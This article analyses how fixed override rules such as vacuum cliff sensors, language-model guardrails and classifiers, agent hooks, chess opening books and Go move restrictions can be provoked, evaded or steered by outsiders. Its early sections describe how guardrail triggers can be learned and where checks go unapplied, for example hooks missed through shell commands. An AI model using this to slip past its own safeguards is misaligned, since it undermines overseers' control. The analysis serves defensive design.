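# How opponents and users exploit fixed override rules that sit outside an agent's planning

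## Planners, override rules and three ways to exploit them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Examples include chess programs, driverless cars, and language models that work through tasks with software tools. Many agents have a *planner*, a part that compares possible actions by predicting their consequences. It may search ahead through future moves, rely on values it learned in training, or reason in words. Many also have *override rules*, which are fixed instructions that replace or block the planner's choice when some condition holds. The planner's predictions leave these rules out, so it compares actions as if whatever it picks will then happen. The condition that sets off a rule is its *trigger*, and what the rule does next, such as stopping, refusing or playing a stored move, is its *response*.

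Designers like fixed override rules because they are quick and easy to inspect, and because they keep working when the planner is wrong. But an opponent, customer or passer-by who learns what triggers a rule can sometimes use it against the agent without having to outplay the planner.

A robot vacuum has all of these parts. In a model that maps the home, the planner is the software that works out a cleaning route. Sensors on the underside detect sudden drops and make the machine back away, whatever the planned route, so that it doesn't fall down the stairs. iRobot's *Error 6. Roomba® 500*, a support page for the Roomba vacuum, explains that the sensors can mistake a dark floor for a drop, and the robot may then back away or spin and report an error. The dark floor is a *false positive*, a harmless case that a rule treats as dangerous. A *false negative* is a dangerous case that a rule lets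 through. iRobot counts only drops of at least 90 mm as cliffs, so a lower step that tips the vacuum over is a false negative.

According to Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?*, dark carpets also set off the sensors on its machines, and owners cannot switch the sensors off because most homes need them. iRobot advises owners to block off the dark area with a virtual barrier, which keeps the robot away from the trigger without changing the rule.

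### Where a rule can sit

Some rules run before the planner and can prevent it from running. A chess program with an opening book, a table of known positions and replies, plays the stored reply without searching when the position is in the table. An input filter can do the same to a language model. It is one kind of *guardrail*, a filter or classifier around a language model that blocks, changes or ends its input or output. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent. A separate model reads each message first, and if the message asks for help with maths homework, the run stops before the main model starts.

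Other rules act on the planner's choice after it is made. An output filter checks a finished answer before the user gets it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach "hooks", short scripts that run at set points in the agent's work. One example in Anthropic's documentation cancels any edit the model is about to make to a file on a protected list. Anthropic calls this "deterministic control", meaning that the script runs every time, whatever the model would have chosen.

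In robotics, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built a more elaborate override in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a "shield" for agents that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield in advance from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. It can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the learner and correct its chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Their example is a car heading for a cliff. A rule that triggers at the edge is too late, so the shield has to keep the car out of every state from which it could no longer avoid the fall. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a test for a shield placed after the learner. The chosen action goes ahead only if a backup controller would still have a safe move from every state the action could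 lead to. Otherwise, the backup's action replaces it. A fixed rule can therefore include a good deal of looking ahead, which its designers did once, in advance.

An emergency brake runs alongside the planner, monitors the situation, and takes over when the vehicle crosses some limit. Engineers call the general arrangement runtime assurance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as a monitor that switches from a learned controller to a trusted backup outside an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the learned controller may act. OpenAI's guardrails can also run in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but the main model may already have done some of the work when the check halts it.

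Terms vary in meaning between fields, so a term alone is a poor guide to how strong the guarantee is. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, a "shield" may be a controller derived from a logical specification. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that language-model researchers often use "supervisor" to mean just a second model that criticises the first.

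Leaving the rule out of the planner's predictions can hurt performance even when nobody is trying to exploit the rule. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents that trained with a shield with agents that received one only after training. The first group learned a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits. The second group could learn an unsafe strategy that contradicted the shield, and the shield's interventions could then do more damage to their performance. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some learning methods ignore overrides of their actions while others adapt to them.

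### Fixed values and trained refusals

Two other mechanisms can look like override rules from outside. One is a fixed value inside the search. A game program may give a whole class of positions a set score, such as zero for draws, instead of analysing them further. An opponent may profit if that score is wrong, but the search still compares it with the scores of other lines. If the search finds a draw several moves ahead, it can choose another line before reaching it. The search does not include an override rule's response in this comparison.

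The other is a *trained refusal*, a language model's learned habit of declining certain requests. The same network that would have written the answer writes the refusal, with no separate component involved. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the mechanisms by what the developer receives. If a classifier interrupts the model's answer, the response ends with a coded refusal marker. If the input fails a validation check, the service returns an error code. If the model itself declines, the developer gets ordinary text. The classifier and the validation check are override rules. The classifier is perhaps a borderline case, because it is itself a trained model and nobody wrote its trigger as a line of code. It still counts because it is outside the planner and its decision holds regardless of what the planner would have done.

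In several of the cases that follow, the rule is not clearly separate from the agent's planning. A Go program's restriction on moves can apply during its search as well as to the move it finally plays. When an AI malware scanner declines to analyse a file, the refusal may come from a filter, training or both, and someone who sees only the refusal often cannot tell which.

### Provoking, evading and steering

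*Provoking* means triggering a rule when it should not fire, in order to get its response. For example, someone can keep the vacuum out of a room by laying a dark mat across the doorway. False positives are normally an occasional nuisance, but a provoker can produce them on demand. When the response stops the system from doing legitimate work, provoking is a form of *denial of service*.

Language-model guardrails produce false positives that opponents or users could exploit. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can trigger the company's classifiers. Someone other than the user can also supply the trigger. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on the Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and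 stored memory. Depending on the classifier, a flagged request goes to a less capable model or is blocked.

*Evading* a rule means doing what it was meant to stop without setting it off. A student who disguises an equation as a question about an invoice might get it past the homework check on the customer-support agent. A rule can also be evaded wherever it isn't checked. OpenAI's input guardrails check only the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails check only the agent that produces the final answer, so whatever passes between agents in the middle needs its own check. Anthropic similarly warns that a hook on the file-editing tools does not fire when the model changes the same file through a typed system command, so an agent may evade the hook without anyone intending it.

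A single trick can sometimes defeat both the planner and the override rule. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety filter can repeat the planner's mistake if it uses the same corrupted camera stream, and recommends that the planner and filter rely on partly independent evidence.

*Steering* means leading the agent into a situation where the rule fires as designed but its response is a mistake. Suppose a delivery robot must stop for any person in its path, and somebody steps in front of it on a level crossing. The robot stops for a real person, as its designers specified, but is left standing on the railway. Chess players have steered programs by heading for positions where the program's stored reply was bad.

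Provoking and steering need different repairs. Better sensors would help the vacuum tell a mat from a staircase, but they would not help the robot on the crossing, which identified the person correctly and needs a different response. Preventing evasion calls for a wider trigger, or for applying the rule in more places. However, a trigger wide enough to catch disguised requests will usually catch more harmless ones too, and someone could use any of those to provoke the rule.

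The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In slides on the NIST website, Vassilev distinguishes the attacker's goal of "availability breakdown", which disrupts timely and reliable access to a model, from that of "integrity violations", which cause incorrect output. Provoking a shutdown is an attack on availability, while slipping a dangerous input past a classifier violates integrity because the classifier gives the wrong label. These categories fit override exploits only loosely. When a player steers a chess program into a bad stored move, the program is still available, and its rule returns the output that its designers put there.

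### What makes a trigger learnable

To exploit an override rule reliably, an outsider has to learn what triggers it. Four conditions make this easier.

The same input should give the same response, because otherwise an experimenter would need many repetitions to separate the effect of a changed word from chance. A script that compares file names meets this condition completely. Classifiers come close, since Anthropic tells developers that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. Responses do vary somewhat between users, because Anthropic is also making its safeguards depend partly on how much it trusts an account. What an experimenter learns on one account may therefore fail on another.

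The response should also be visible. The Roomba announces its error aloud. Anthropic's service returns the policy category behind a classifier's refusal, and its apps show a notice when a request has moved to another model. Honest users need this information to respond sensibly. For example, a researcher whose work has set off the biology classifier needs it to know whether to rephrase the question or apply for verified access. An experimenter can learn from the same information that an attempt has hit the rule, and roughly which one, so hiding it would slow both of them down.

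Some attempts to exploit a rule are also more expensive than others. A free online game against a chess program takes only some of a player's time, while an experiment with a moving car can be much more expensive. Anthropic deliberately charges for some attempts. When its biology, distillation or frontier-model classifiers stop a request before any output appears, the company bills for it "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". (Distillation here means extracting a model's internal reasoning, and the frontier-model classifier covers work on building advanced language models.) Refusals in other categories are free if they come before any output. Anthropic explains that the three billed categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. This is sensible, since honest users pay more often under a charge on every refusal if the classifier often blocks them by mistake.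 It also means that attempts are cheapest in the categories where false positives are more common, which are the ones a provoker would look for.

Finally, the rule should stay the same after a loss. A human player who falls into a trap will probably avoid it next time, but a program will repeat a stored move in the same position unless somebody edits the table or the program can learn from the result. Deployed classifiers fall between these two cases. Anthropic continues to adjust its own to reduce false positives, so what an outsider learns about them holds until the next change and may then be out of date.

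These conditions matter more for some exploits than for others. A provoker needs only one input that triggers the rule, and may find it already published, as on iRobot's page about dark floors. An evader needs an input that achieves the forbidden purpose without triggering the rule, and finding one usually takes more trials. Someone steering the agent must know the rule's response as well as its trigger, because the exploit depends on a situation where that response is wrong.

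### A worked example

In an invented example, a planner must choose between path A, which it values at 5, and path B, which it values at 10. Path B has an override rule that the planner's predictions leave out and that an opponent knows how to trigger. The rule's response is worth −8 to the agent.

The planner compares 5 for path A with 10 for path B and chooses B. The opponent then triggers the rule, and the agent gets −8, which is 18 less than the planner predicted and 13 less than path A would have given. The planner made no error in its search, and its value for B would have been right if the rule had not been triggered.

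Now let the rule fire with probability *p*. The agent gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −8 with probability *p*, so path B is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 10 − 18*p*.

Path A is better when 10 − 18*p* is less than 5, that is, when *p* exceeds 5/18, or about 0.28.

| Probability that the rule fires | Value of path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | B |
| 0.01 | 9.82 | B |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | B |
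| 0.28 | 4.96 | A, barely |
| 0.5 | 1 | A |
| 1 | −8 | A |

Suppose that in ordinary use the rule fires by accident once in a hundred times. Tests under those conditions would put path B at 9.82, and the designers would have little reason to worry that the planner ignores the rule. But an opponent who has learned the trigger can raise *p* from 0.01 to nearly 1 whenever that helps them. A false positive rate from ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will do against somebody who wants the rule to fire.

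The threshold also depends on how bad the response is. If path A is worth *a*, path B is worth *b* and the response is worth *r*, with *b* > *a* > *r*, then path A is better once *p* exceeds (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *r*). A harmless stop worth 0 instead of −8 would raise the threshold from 0.28 to 0.5, and a disaster worth −90 would lower it to 0.05. If the response were worth at least as much as path A, path B would never be the worse choice, however often the opponent fired the rule.

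The opponent benefits from repeated play. If the opponent gains whatever the agent loses, each firing of the rule earns the opponent 18 points more than leaving the rule alone. An opponent who loses 90 points in failed attempts to find the trigger recovers them after five rounds, and every later round is a net gain as long as the rule stays the same and the planner keeps valuing path B at 10.

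## Chess engines: opening books and the fifty-move rule

A chess program, or engine, chooses most of its moves by search, which serves as its planner. It tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of possible continuations. Games are too long to search to the end, so the engine stops at some depth and scores each position there, usually in pawns, based on factors such as material and king safety. It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks the moves that score best for it, and plays the first move of the best line.

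IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, searched about 126 million positions a second on average. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that in three minutes it searched every line to a depth of about 12 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, and followed some forcing lines to around 40. Anything beyond that limit, called the engine's *horizon*, affects its choice only through the score of the last position it reaches. In the second game of the match, Kasparov resigned a position that he could have drawn by giving check forever. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, note that the drawing line lay slightly beyond Deep Blue's horizon, so the machine had allowed the draw without detecting it.

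### Weak lines in Crafty's book

In an opening book, the trigger is a stored position and the response is the move stored with it. Books save the engine search time and give it openings that grandmasters have studied for decades, but they also contain mistakes.

Crafty, an engine that played on internet chess servers in the 1990s, gave opponents many chances to find mistakes in its opening book. Its programmer, Hyatt (1999), reported that it typically played over 20,000 games a year. Many human players looked for a weak line that the program followed repeatedly, played it until they found a way to win, and then replayed the winning game many times. Hyatt called these prepared wins "cooks". This is steering, because the position really was in the book but the stored move was bad.

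The manual for version 15 of Crafty shows how weak lines got into its opening book. Hyatt built the main book automatically from collections of grandmaster games, storing up to the first 60 moves of each. A higher limit keeps the program in its book longer, but also makes the program more likely to follow an old game into a poor move. Users could require a move to appear in several games before it entered the book, which removed many one-off blunders. When choosing a move, the program also dropped any that had never led to a win, but a move with one win and nineteen losses could survive.

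Players could often tell when a move came from the opening book because the engine replied almost instantly. The manual's sample output shows a book move taking about a hundredth of a second and a searched move taking more than fifteen seconds.

Crafty picked its book moves at random from the top few candidates, with better-ranked moves more likely. It ranked them by how often people had played them, how often they had won, the engine's evaluation and what it had learned from earlier games. Online, Hyatt normally let it choose among five candidates, but he used three against titled players and two against other computers to keep out dubious openings. This improved Crafty's average opening against stronger opponents but also made it easier to predict. If an opponent's prepared line needs four particular choices from Crafty, and every candidate is equally likely, the line comes up on average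 once in 625 games with five candidates per choice and once in 16 with two.

### From hand editing to book learning

Hyatt's first fix was to edit the book by hand whenever somebody found a cook. Alongside the large book, Crafty had a small one in which he could mark a move with an exclamation mark or a question mark. If any move in a position had an exclamation mark, the program played only moves marked that way. A question mark ruled a move out. If that left no book move, Crafty searched the position as usual, so one question mark could switch off the override at a single position and return the decision to the planner. Rebuilding the small book took a fraction of a second. Noticing the cook among thousands of games took much longer, and until Hyatt did, anyone who knew it could keep winning.

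Hyatt then automated the editing. After leaving the book, Crafty recorded its search score for each of its next ten moves and looked for a trend. Hyatt explained what the trends mean in forum posts that Chess Programming Wiki's *Book Learning* quotes. A good score that keeps rising is a sign of a good line. A good score that starts to fall may mean that the program took a pawn in the opening and its search is now finding the drawbacks. A poor score that rises may mean that the program sacrificed a pawn and is getting compensation for it. Crafty combined the level and direction of the scores into one learned value for the book line.

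Crafty also gave more weight to scores from deeper searches and to bad scores against stronger opponents, and less weight to scores against weaker opponents. If a move's learned value fell below a set limit, Crafty treated the move as if Hyatt had marked it with a question mark. A high enough value had the same effect as an exclamation mark.

Ten moves can be too few to expose a bad opening. The scores may be reasonable at first even though the opening leads to a type of position that the engine plays badly, so the engine keeps losing with it. Hyatt added result learning for this case. After Crafty lost by checkmate or resignation, it stepped back through the book line to the last point where it had more than one move to choose from, and flagged the move it had chosen as "never play again". If the alternatives lost too, the flags moved back towards the start of the line. An opponent could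 then win once with a prepared line, but the same sequence would not come up again.

Crafty's third kind of learning affected its search. When the score dropped sharply from one search to the next, Crafty saved the position and its score in a file that it kept between games, which could hold 65,536 positions. It loaded these into memory at the start of each later search. In the manual's example of a trapped knight, the score is +0.277 at the first move and −2.122 three moves later, when the search finds the loss. In the next game, the search can find the stored score several moves earlier, and Crafty can choose a different move. If the trap begins further back, Crafty saves a bad score three or four moves earlier in each new game.

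Users could also send their learning files to Hyatt, who merged them into a master copy for everyone. When a player beat one copy of Crafty, other copies could then learn from the game. In one of the forum posts, Hyatt described his own fix, book learning, as "very effective".

Result learning can reject sound openings, because losing a game doesn't prove that the opening was bad. If Crafty reached a good position and blundered forty moves later, it still banned the book move. Marty Hirsch, who wrote the engine MChess Pro, warned that programs which only make unsuccessful moves less likely narrow their books over time. This may improve results against one opponent but worsen them against others. A strong opponent would also have some influence over the book, since each win could remove a sound opening. Hirsch's program could add moves as well as delete them, to keep some variety. Another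 engine, RomiChess, copied winning lines into its book whichever side had played them, so it also learned the prepared lines that opponents used to beat it.

### Deep Blue's sixth game

An opening book can also make up for a weakness in an engine's search. The usual example is the last game of the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. Kasparov had Black and chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he seldom played. On his seventh move he attacked a white knight by pushing a pawn to h6 (7...h6). Deep Blue replied from its book with 8.Nxe6, giving up the knight for a pawn and a lasting attack on Kasparov's king, which could no longer reach safety. Kasparov resigned after move 19.

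Grandmasters knew the sacrifice well, but engines of the time had difficulty finding it because the reward came many moves later. Programmers had reportedly barred several engines from playing it, since the engines lost too often afterwards. Such a ban, which is also an override rule, would have made the engine retreat the knight, and the grandmaster Seirawan judged in *1997 Rematch* that Black is fine after the retreat. A player who knew of the ban could therefore play 7...h6 against those engines at little risk.

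Some people think Kasparov was betting on this. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, thought 7...h6 might have been a deliberate anti-computer move, one chosen because engines handle the resulting position badly. Kasparov later gave a similar explanation, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes from a 2018 article. He said he knew the move could provoke a very strong sacrifice, but that machines don't give up a piece for a pawn without calculating a concrete result. He expected the knight to retreat because he assumed 8.Nxe6 was not in the database that grandmasters had prepared for Deep Blue. When the machine played it at once, he concluded that somebody had added the move.

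The other explanation is that Kasparov mixed up his moves. Black normally plays the bishop to d6 first and pushes the pawn a move later. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, thought it unlikely that he had chosen the line on purpose and pointed to the horror on his face when he realised what he had done. Seirawan, who was commentating, also saw the reaction and concluded that Kasparov had transposed his moves and fallen into a well-known book trap. The Independent also attributed the mistake to a forgotten bishop move.

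Kasparov's horrified expression doesn't settle much, because his own account also explains it: his bet had just failed. The explanation quoted from him came two decades after the game, and a champion has reason to prefer a failed gamble to a beginner's slip. But he had spent much of the match choosing unfamiliar openings to take the machine away from its preparation, and this move would fit that plan. Both explanations are possible, though an accident needs fewer assumptions. If the 2018 account is right, Kasparov was trying to steer the engine into a known weakness of engines in general, and the attempt failed because of a stored move he didn't know about.

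### Two kinds of opening book

The grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues made Deep Blue's small opening book of about 4,000 positions mostly by hand, and the team had the machine check each position overnight. They prepared most heavily for openings they expected from Kasparov, but Campbell and colleagues say that none of that preparation came up in the match. If 8.Nxe6 came from this book, it was there as general opening knowledge. The team also had an even smaller table, which they called the "override" book, for last-minute corrections before a game.

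When the hand-made book had no move, Deep Blue used its *extended book*, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. The team's formula gave each recorded move in a position a bonus or penalty based on how often and how recently strong players had chosen it, how the games had ended, and whether commentators had praised or criticised it. Deep Blue then searched as usual, with the bonus or penalty added. For example, it preferred a move with a bonus of 10 points (a tenth of a pawn) as long as the search rated that move no more than 10 points below the best alternative.

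These bonuses are much harder to exploit than an ordinary book. The largest were about half a pawn, so the search would still reject a recommended move that lost a knight, provided it found the loss. With an ordinary book, the engine plays the stored move without searching, however bad it is. But the extended book could also act as an override. When one move's bonus was very large and the others' were much smaller, Deep Blue could play that move at once without searching. In game 2 of the match, nine moves came from the hand-made book and the next eight came straight from the extended book in this way. After that, the bonuses only adjusted the search slightly, by 17 points on one move and 9 on another.

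An instant 8.Nxe6 could therefore have come from either book, with the same practical effect on Kasparov. Seirawan wrote that the machine "was told to sacrifice a Knight", which suggests the hand-made book. But he also noted that 7...h6 had a poor reputation because of its results in earlier games, and good results for White could have given the sacrifice a large bonus in the extended book.

Seirawan thought that later in the game Kasparov missed a chance to exploit a weakness in Deep Blue's search instead. He suggested that Kasparov, playing Black, should have made quiet moves on the other side of the board and invited the machine to win his queen for a rook and a bishop. Engines score that trade as a gain, but here it would have relieved Black's position. Like the best-known exploits of the fifty-move rule, this plan relies on the engine using a wrong score to compare its options, not on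 a stored move.

### The fifty-move rule and the price of a draw

Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, traces the rule to a 1561 book by Ruy López and explains that it stops players from continuing indefinitely in a position that cannot be won. It can also save a player who is about to lose. At a world championship event in 2024, Alexander Donchenko faced checkmate from the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura on move 128, but he stopped the clock and claimed a draw, which the arbiter upheld (Onmanorama, 2024).

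An engine has to give a draw a score, usually zero, to compare it with its other options. Deep Blue gave draws a main score of zero and used a second score to choose between different draws. Many engines also have a *contempt* setting, which raises or lowers the score of a draw. With positive contempt, a draw counts as slightly bad, so the engine avoids draws against opponents it should beat. Deep Blue had a contempt table that depended on the opponent, the state of the match and the pieces left on the board. Crafty always scored draws as exactly zero against other computers because, according to its manual, it might otherwise wreck its position trying to avoid a repetition.

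When the pawns lock together and neither side can break through, extra pieces may be worth nothing. A human player can often see that such a position is a fortress, which the stronger side can't enter. An engine that mainly counts material may still rate the stronger side as far ahead. Its search can't find the draw until the fifty-move count has nearly run out, because the count starts a hundred plies of shuffling pieces before the draw, far beyond the search horizon.

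Suppose an engine evaluates a blocked position at +1.5 when it is really a draw. While the draw is beyond its search horizon, the engine moves its pieces back and forth and keeps scoring the position at +1.5. Then the search finds that a few more quiet moves will bring a score of 0. If giving away a pawn would restart the fifty-move count and lower the evaluation to +0.5, the engine gives up the pawn, because 0.5 is more than 0. This pushes the draw back beyond the horizon, but the engine has lost a pawn, and if the sacrifice also opens a way in for the opponent, it may now be losing.

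Engine programmers call this the *horizon effect*: the engine makes a damaging move that only delays an unwelcome result, and the delay makes the result disappear from the search. In general, if the engine scores the blocked position at *E* and counts a draw as −*c*, where *c* is the contempt, it will give up material worth *s* to avoid the draw whenever

*E* − *s* > −*c*, or in other words *s* < *E* + *c*.

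With *E* at 1.5 and no contempt, the engine will give up as much as a pawn and a half to avoid a draw. A contempt of 0.5 raises the limit to two pawns. An opponent can exploit either value, and can increase *E* by giving the engine material that is useless in the blocked position.

### Zappa against Rybka, game 4

In September 2007 the engines Rybka and Zappa played a ten-game match in Mexico City for a prize of $10,000. Human operators made the moves on the board and handled draw offers. In game 4 Rybka had more material, but Zappa had a fortress. Doggers, who watched from beside the board, reports in *What a way to win* that Rybka's operator offered a draw around move 100. Zappa's operator, Erdogan Günes, turned it down, although Doggers thought Zappa had no winning chances.

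During the game, Doggers asked why. Günes knew that fifty moves without a capture or pawn move would soon have passed. He also knew that Rybka took the fifty-move rule into account and scored its own position above zero because of its extra material. So he expected it to sacrifice a pawn to avoid the draw, and it did. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Rybka later gave up two more pawns, and Zappa won after 180 moves.

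The win decided the match, which Zappa won 5½–4½. If game 4 had been drawn and every other result had stayed the same, the score would have been 5–5. The game is unusually good evidence of a deliberate exploit because Günes explained his prediction before the result was known, whereas Kasparov explained 7...h6 after his defeat. Günes did the planning, and Zappa's program only had to hold its fortress and take what Rybka gave up. Doggers found it odd that the arbiter had to approve an agreed draw but had no say when an operator refused one, and he lost interest in matches between computers.

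### Nakamura's blockades

Human players had found the same weakness online. The chess blogger Mackenzie relayed a reader's account of Nakamura playing one-minute games against an engine. Nakamura would sacrifice material to block the position, then draw by the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. His server rating was about 3300 and the engine's was 3600, so each draw earned him rating points.

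In a 2004 game against the engine Fritz 7, Mackenzie blundered badly, but Fritz then let him block the whole board. Both sides made 49 aimless moves before Fritz pushed a pawn and restarted the count. After another 48, it pushed a second pawn. It then ran out of ways to continue, and the game ended in a draw on move 192. The timing fits a search that detects the draw only at the last moment. Fritz lost nothing, however, because it still had harmless pawn moves available. An opponent can win from such a position only if every move that restarts the count seriously damages the engine's position.

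In 2008 Nakamura managed this against Rybka in a three-minute game, which Copeland recounts in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* from memory of the live broadcast. Nakamura opened passively and let Rybka push its pawns forward until they locked the board. Then he twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, which players call "losing the exchange" and textbooks value at about two pawns. He lost very little by doing so, because a rook has no open lines to use in a blocked position, but Rybka's evaluation still counted the material in full. By the arithmetic above, two exchanges would increase what Rybka would give up to avoid a draw by as much as four pawns.

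With the fifty-move draw approaching, Rybka tried a pawn break, the only way left to avoid it. Copeland calls the pawn break a serious error. Short of time, the engine then missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, apparently for fun, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

Copeland recalls that Nakamura and other masters worked out their methods by trial and error, while the engine repeated the same strategic mistakes game after game. Crafty's kind of learning would have been of limited help against these players, because it recorded particular positions and book lines, and a player can reach a locked pawn structure in countless ways without repeating a position from an earlier game.

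### Why this was not an override

Rybka's planner chose the pawn sacrifice; the program had no separate instruction to give up a pawn after 49 quiet moves. Its search found the draw, which scored 0, and chose the sacrifice because it scored higher. From outside, Günes still seems to have done what Crafty's opponents did. He knew the condition that would trigger a bad response, waited for it, and took advantage of it.

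The score of zero was correct, since the position was a draw. Rybka's mistake was in the score it compared with zero, because it evaluated a blocked position as if the extra material could be used. Programmers who use contempt deliberately make the draw score slightly wrong, which can enlarge the mistake, but an engine without contempt can still make it. This is therefore a case of fixed values inside a search that doesn't look far enough ahead to expose their errors.

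Asking whether a better planner would have avoided a mistake helps distinguish planning errors from errors caused by a fixed override rule. If Rybka had searched far enough to see that Zappa's fortress would hold and that the lost pawn would matter, it would have accepted the draw. Crafty would have played into every refuted line in its opening book however deeply it searched, because it plays book moves without searching. If Rybka's programmers had hard-coded a compulsory pawn move, much like the hard-coded limits on moves in some Go programs, a deeper search might not have saved it.

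Predictable valuations can be as useful to an opponent as fixed rules. Günes could predict Rybka's response about as reliably as a server player could predict Crafty's next book move. But predictable valuations are harder to repair, because a programmer has to change the evaluation rather than delete one line from a table.

### Repairs to the evaluation

The most obvious repair is a detector that gives blocked positions a score near zero. Mackenzie suggested one but recognized that many positions are almost blocked, so somebody has to decide when the detector should fire. If it fires too easily, the engine will avoid positions that it could win, and if it is too strict, an opponent can evade it by leaving one file nearly open. In a postscript, Mackenzie found possible winning tries for White in his own game against Fritz, which he had just called utterly blocked. He needed a long analysis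 to conclude that they probably failed.

*The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) reports on eight games between Rybka 3 and the grandmaster Vadim Milov, for which the Rybka team set the engine's contempt to 50. Rybka won one and drew one of the two games without a material handicap, but Milov won the match 4½ to 3½ with help from the handicaps. In one game, Rybka started a pawn down and the position closed early. Milov built an attack while the engine made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay.

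Kaufman concluded that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions much better than earlier versions, especially with high contempt, but still needed more incentive to avoid them. He thought he should have set contempt higher in the handicap games, which might have prevented some of the blocking moves. When Rybka was behind in material, it often closed the position itself to make a draw more likely. High contempt discourages this, so it is most useful before the pawns lock. It is most dangerous afterwards, because the engine will then make larger concessions to escape a draw.

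By 2014 the blockade was working less well for Nakamura, who lost a four-game match that year 3–1 to Stockfish, then the strongest engine. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Stockfish had no opening book or table of solved endgames, so its opponent had no stored moves to exploit. Nakamura could consult an older version of Rybka in the first two games. He played the other two without it but started a pawn ahead.

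In game 2 Nakamura shut down the lines of attack, and Klein thought he might be trying to make Stockfish weaken itself to avoid the fifty-move rule, as he had done to engines before. But Nakamura broke the blockade himself on move 115, pushing a pawn because Rybka's analysis indicated that Stockfish was preparing a breakthrough and had an advantage of nearly a pawn. The push left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147. Klein believed Nakamura could have drawn all four games. The result doesn't prove that Stockfish had become immune to the trick, since Nakamura gave up the blockade before the engine had to choose between a draw and a bad sacrifice.

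Engines have since changed how they score such positions. In the early 2020s, Stockfish's developers removed the contempt setting and replaced most of the handwritten evaluation with a neural network, which learned to score positions from a very large number of examples. Stockfish also began to shrink its evaluation towards zero as the fifty-move count rises. A large advantage therefore shrinks as the pieces shuffle, which favours making a useful pawn move while a good one is still available instead of waiting until the forty-ninth move. Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, uses a network that takes the count as an input and estimates separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It can give a fortress a high chance of a draw even when one side has far more material.

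Even with these changes, an engine that scores a fortress at +1.5 when the count restarts will prefer giving up a pawn to taking a draw. The changes make that mistake rarer, and today's engines are so much stronger than any human that a human player would struggle to reach a sound blockade.

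## KataGo: a rule against passing and the opponent that exploited it

Crafty came with its opening book, but researchers added an override rule to the Go program KataGo themselves, to stop an opponent that was beating it. Another opponent then learned to win by exploiting the rule. The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose to study it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

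### Passing, scoring and seki

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Under the scoring that Wang and colleagues used, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

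A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning unable to avoid capture, and remove them before counting. Programs score mechanically under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. Every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody. A few dead enemy stones can therefore cancel a large territory unless its owner captures them before passing.

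Wang and colleagues used a version of these rules that automatically removes some dead stones, based on two definitions in KataGo's published rules. A group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. A region is a player's *pass-alive territory* if every group of that player's stones bordering it is pass-alive, and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to such a group. The computer removes enemy stones from this territory before counting because they have no room to survive there. A large open territory does not qualify, because many of its points are not next to the surrounding stones.

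A *seki* is a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. In the simplest kind, a black group and a white group share two empty points and have no other liberties. If Black plays on one of the points, the black group has only one liberty left, and White captures it by playing there. The same happens to White if White plays first. Both players do best to leave the seki alone, and to pass if they have nothing else worth playing.

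### Training an opponent against a frozen program

KataGo's planner combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible move, including a pass, and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search then explores the promising moves, adding one position to its tree at each step. The amount of search before each move is measured by the number of these steps, called visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional without search, when it uses only the network's probabilities, and better than any human with more than 128 visits.

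KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their own program against a copy of KataGo whose network no longer changed. They kept only the new program's moves as training data, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The program could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's weights. When searching, it looked for the best move on its own turns and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

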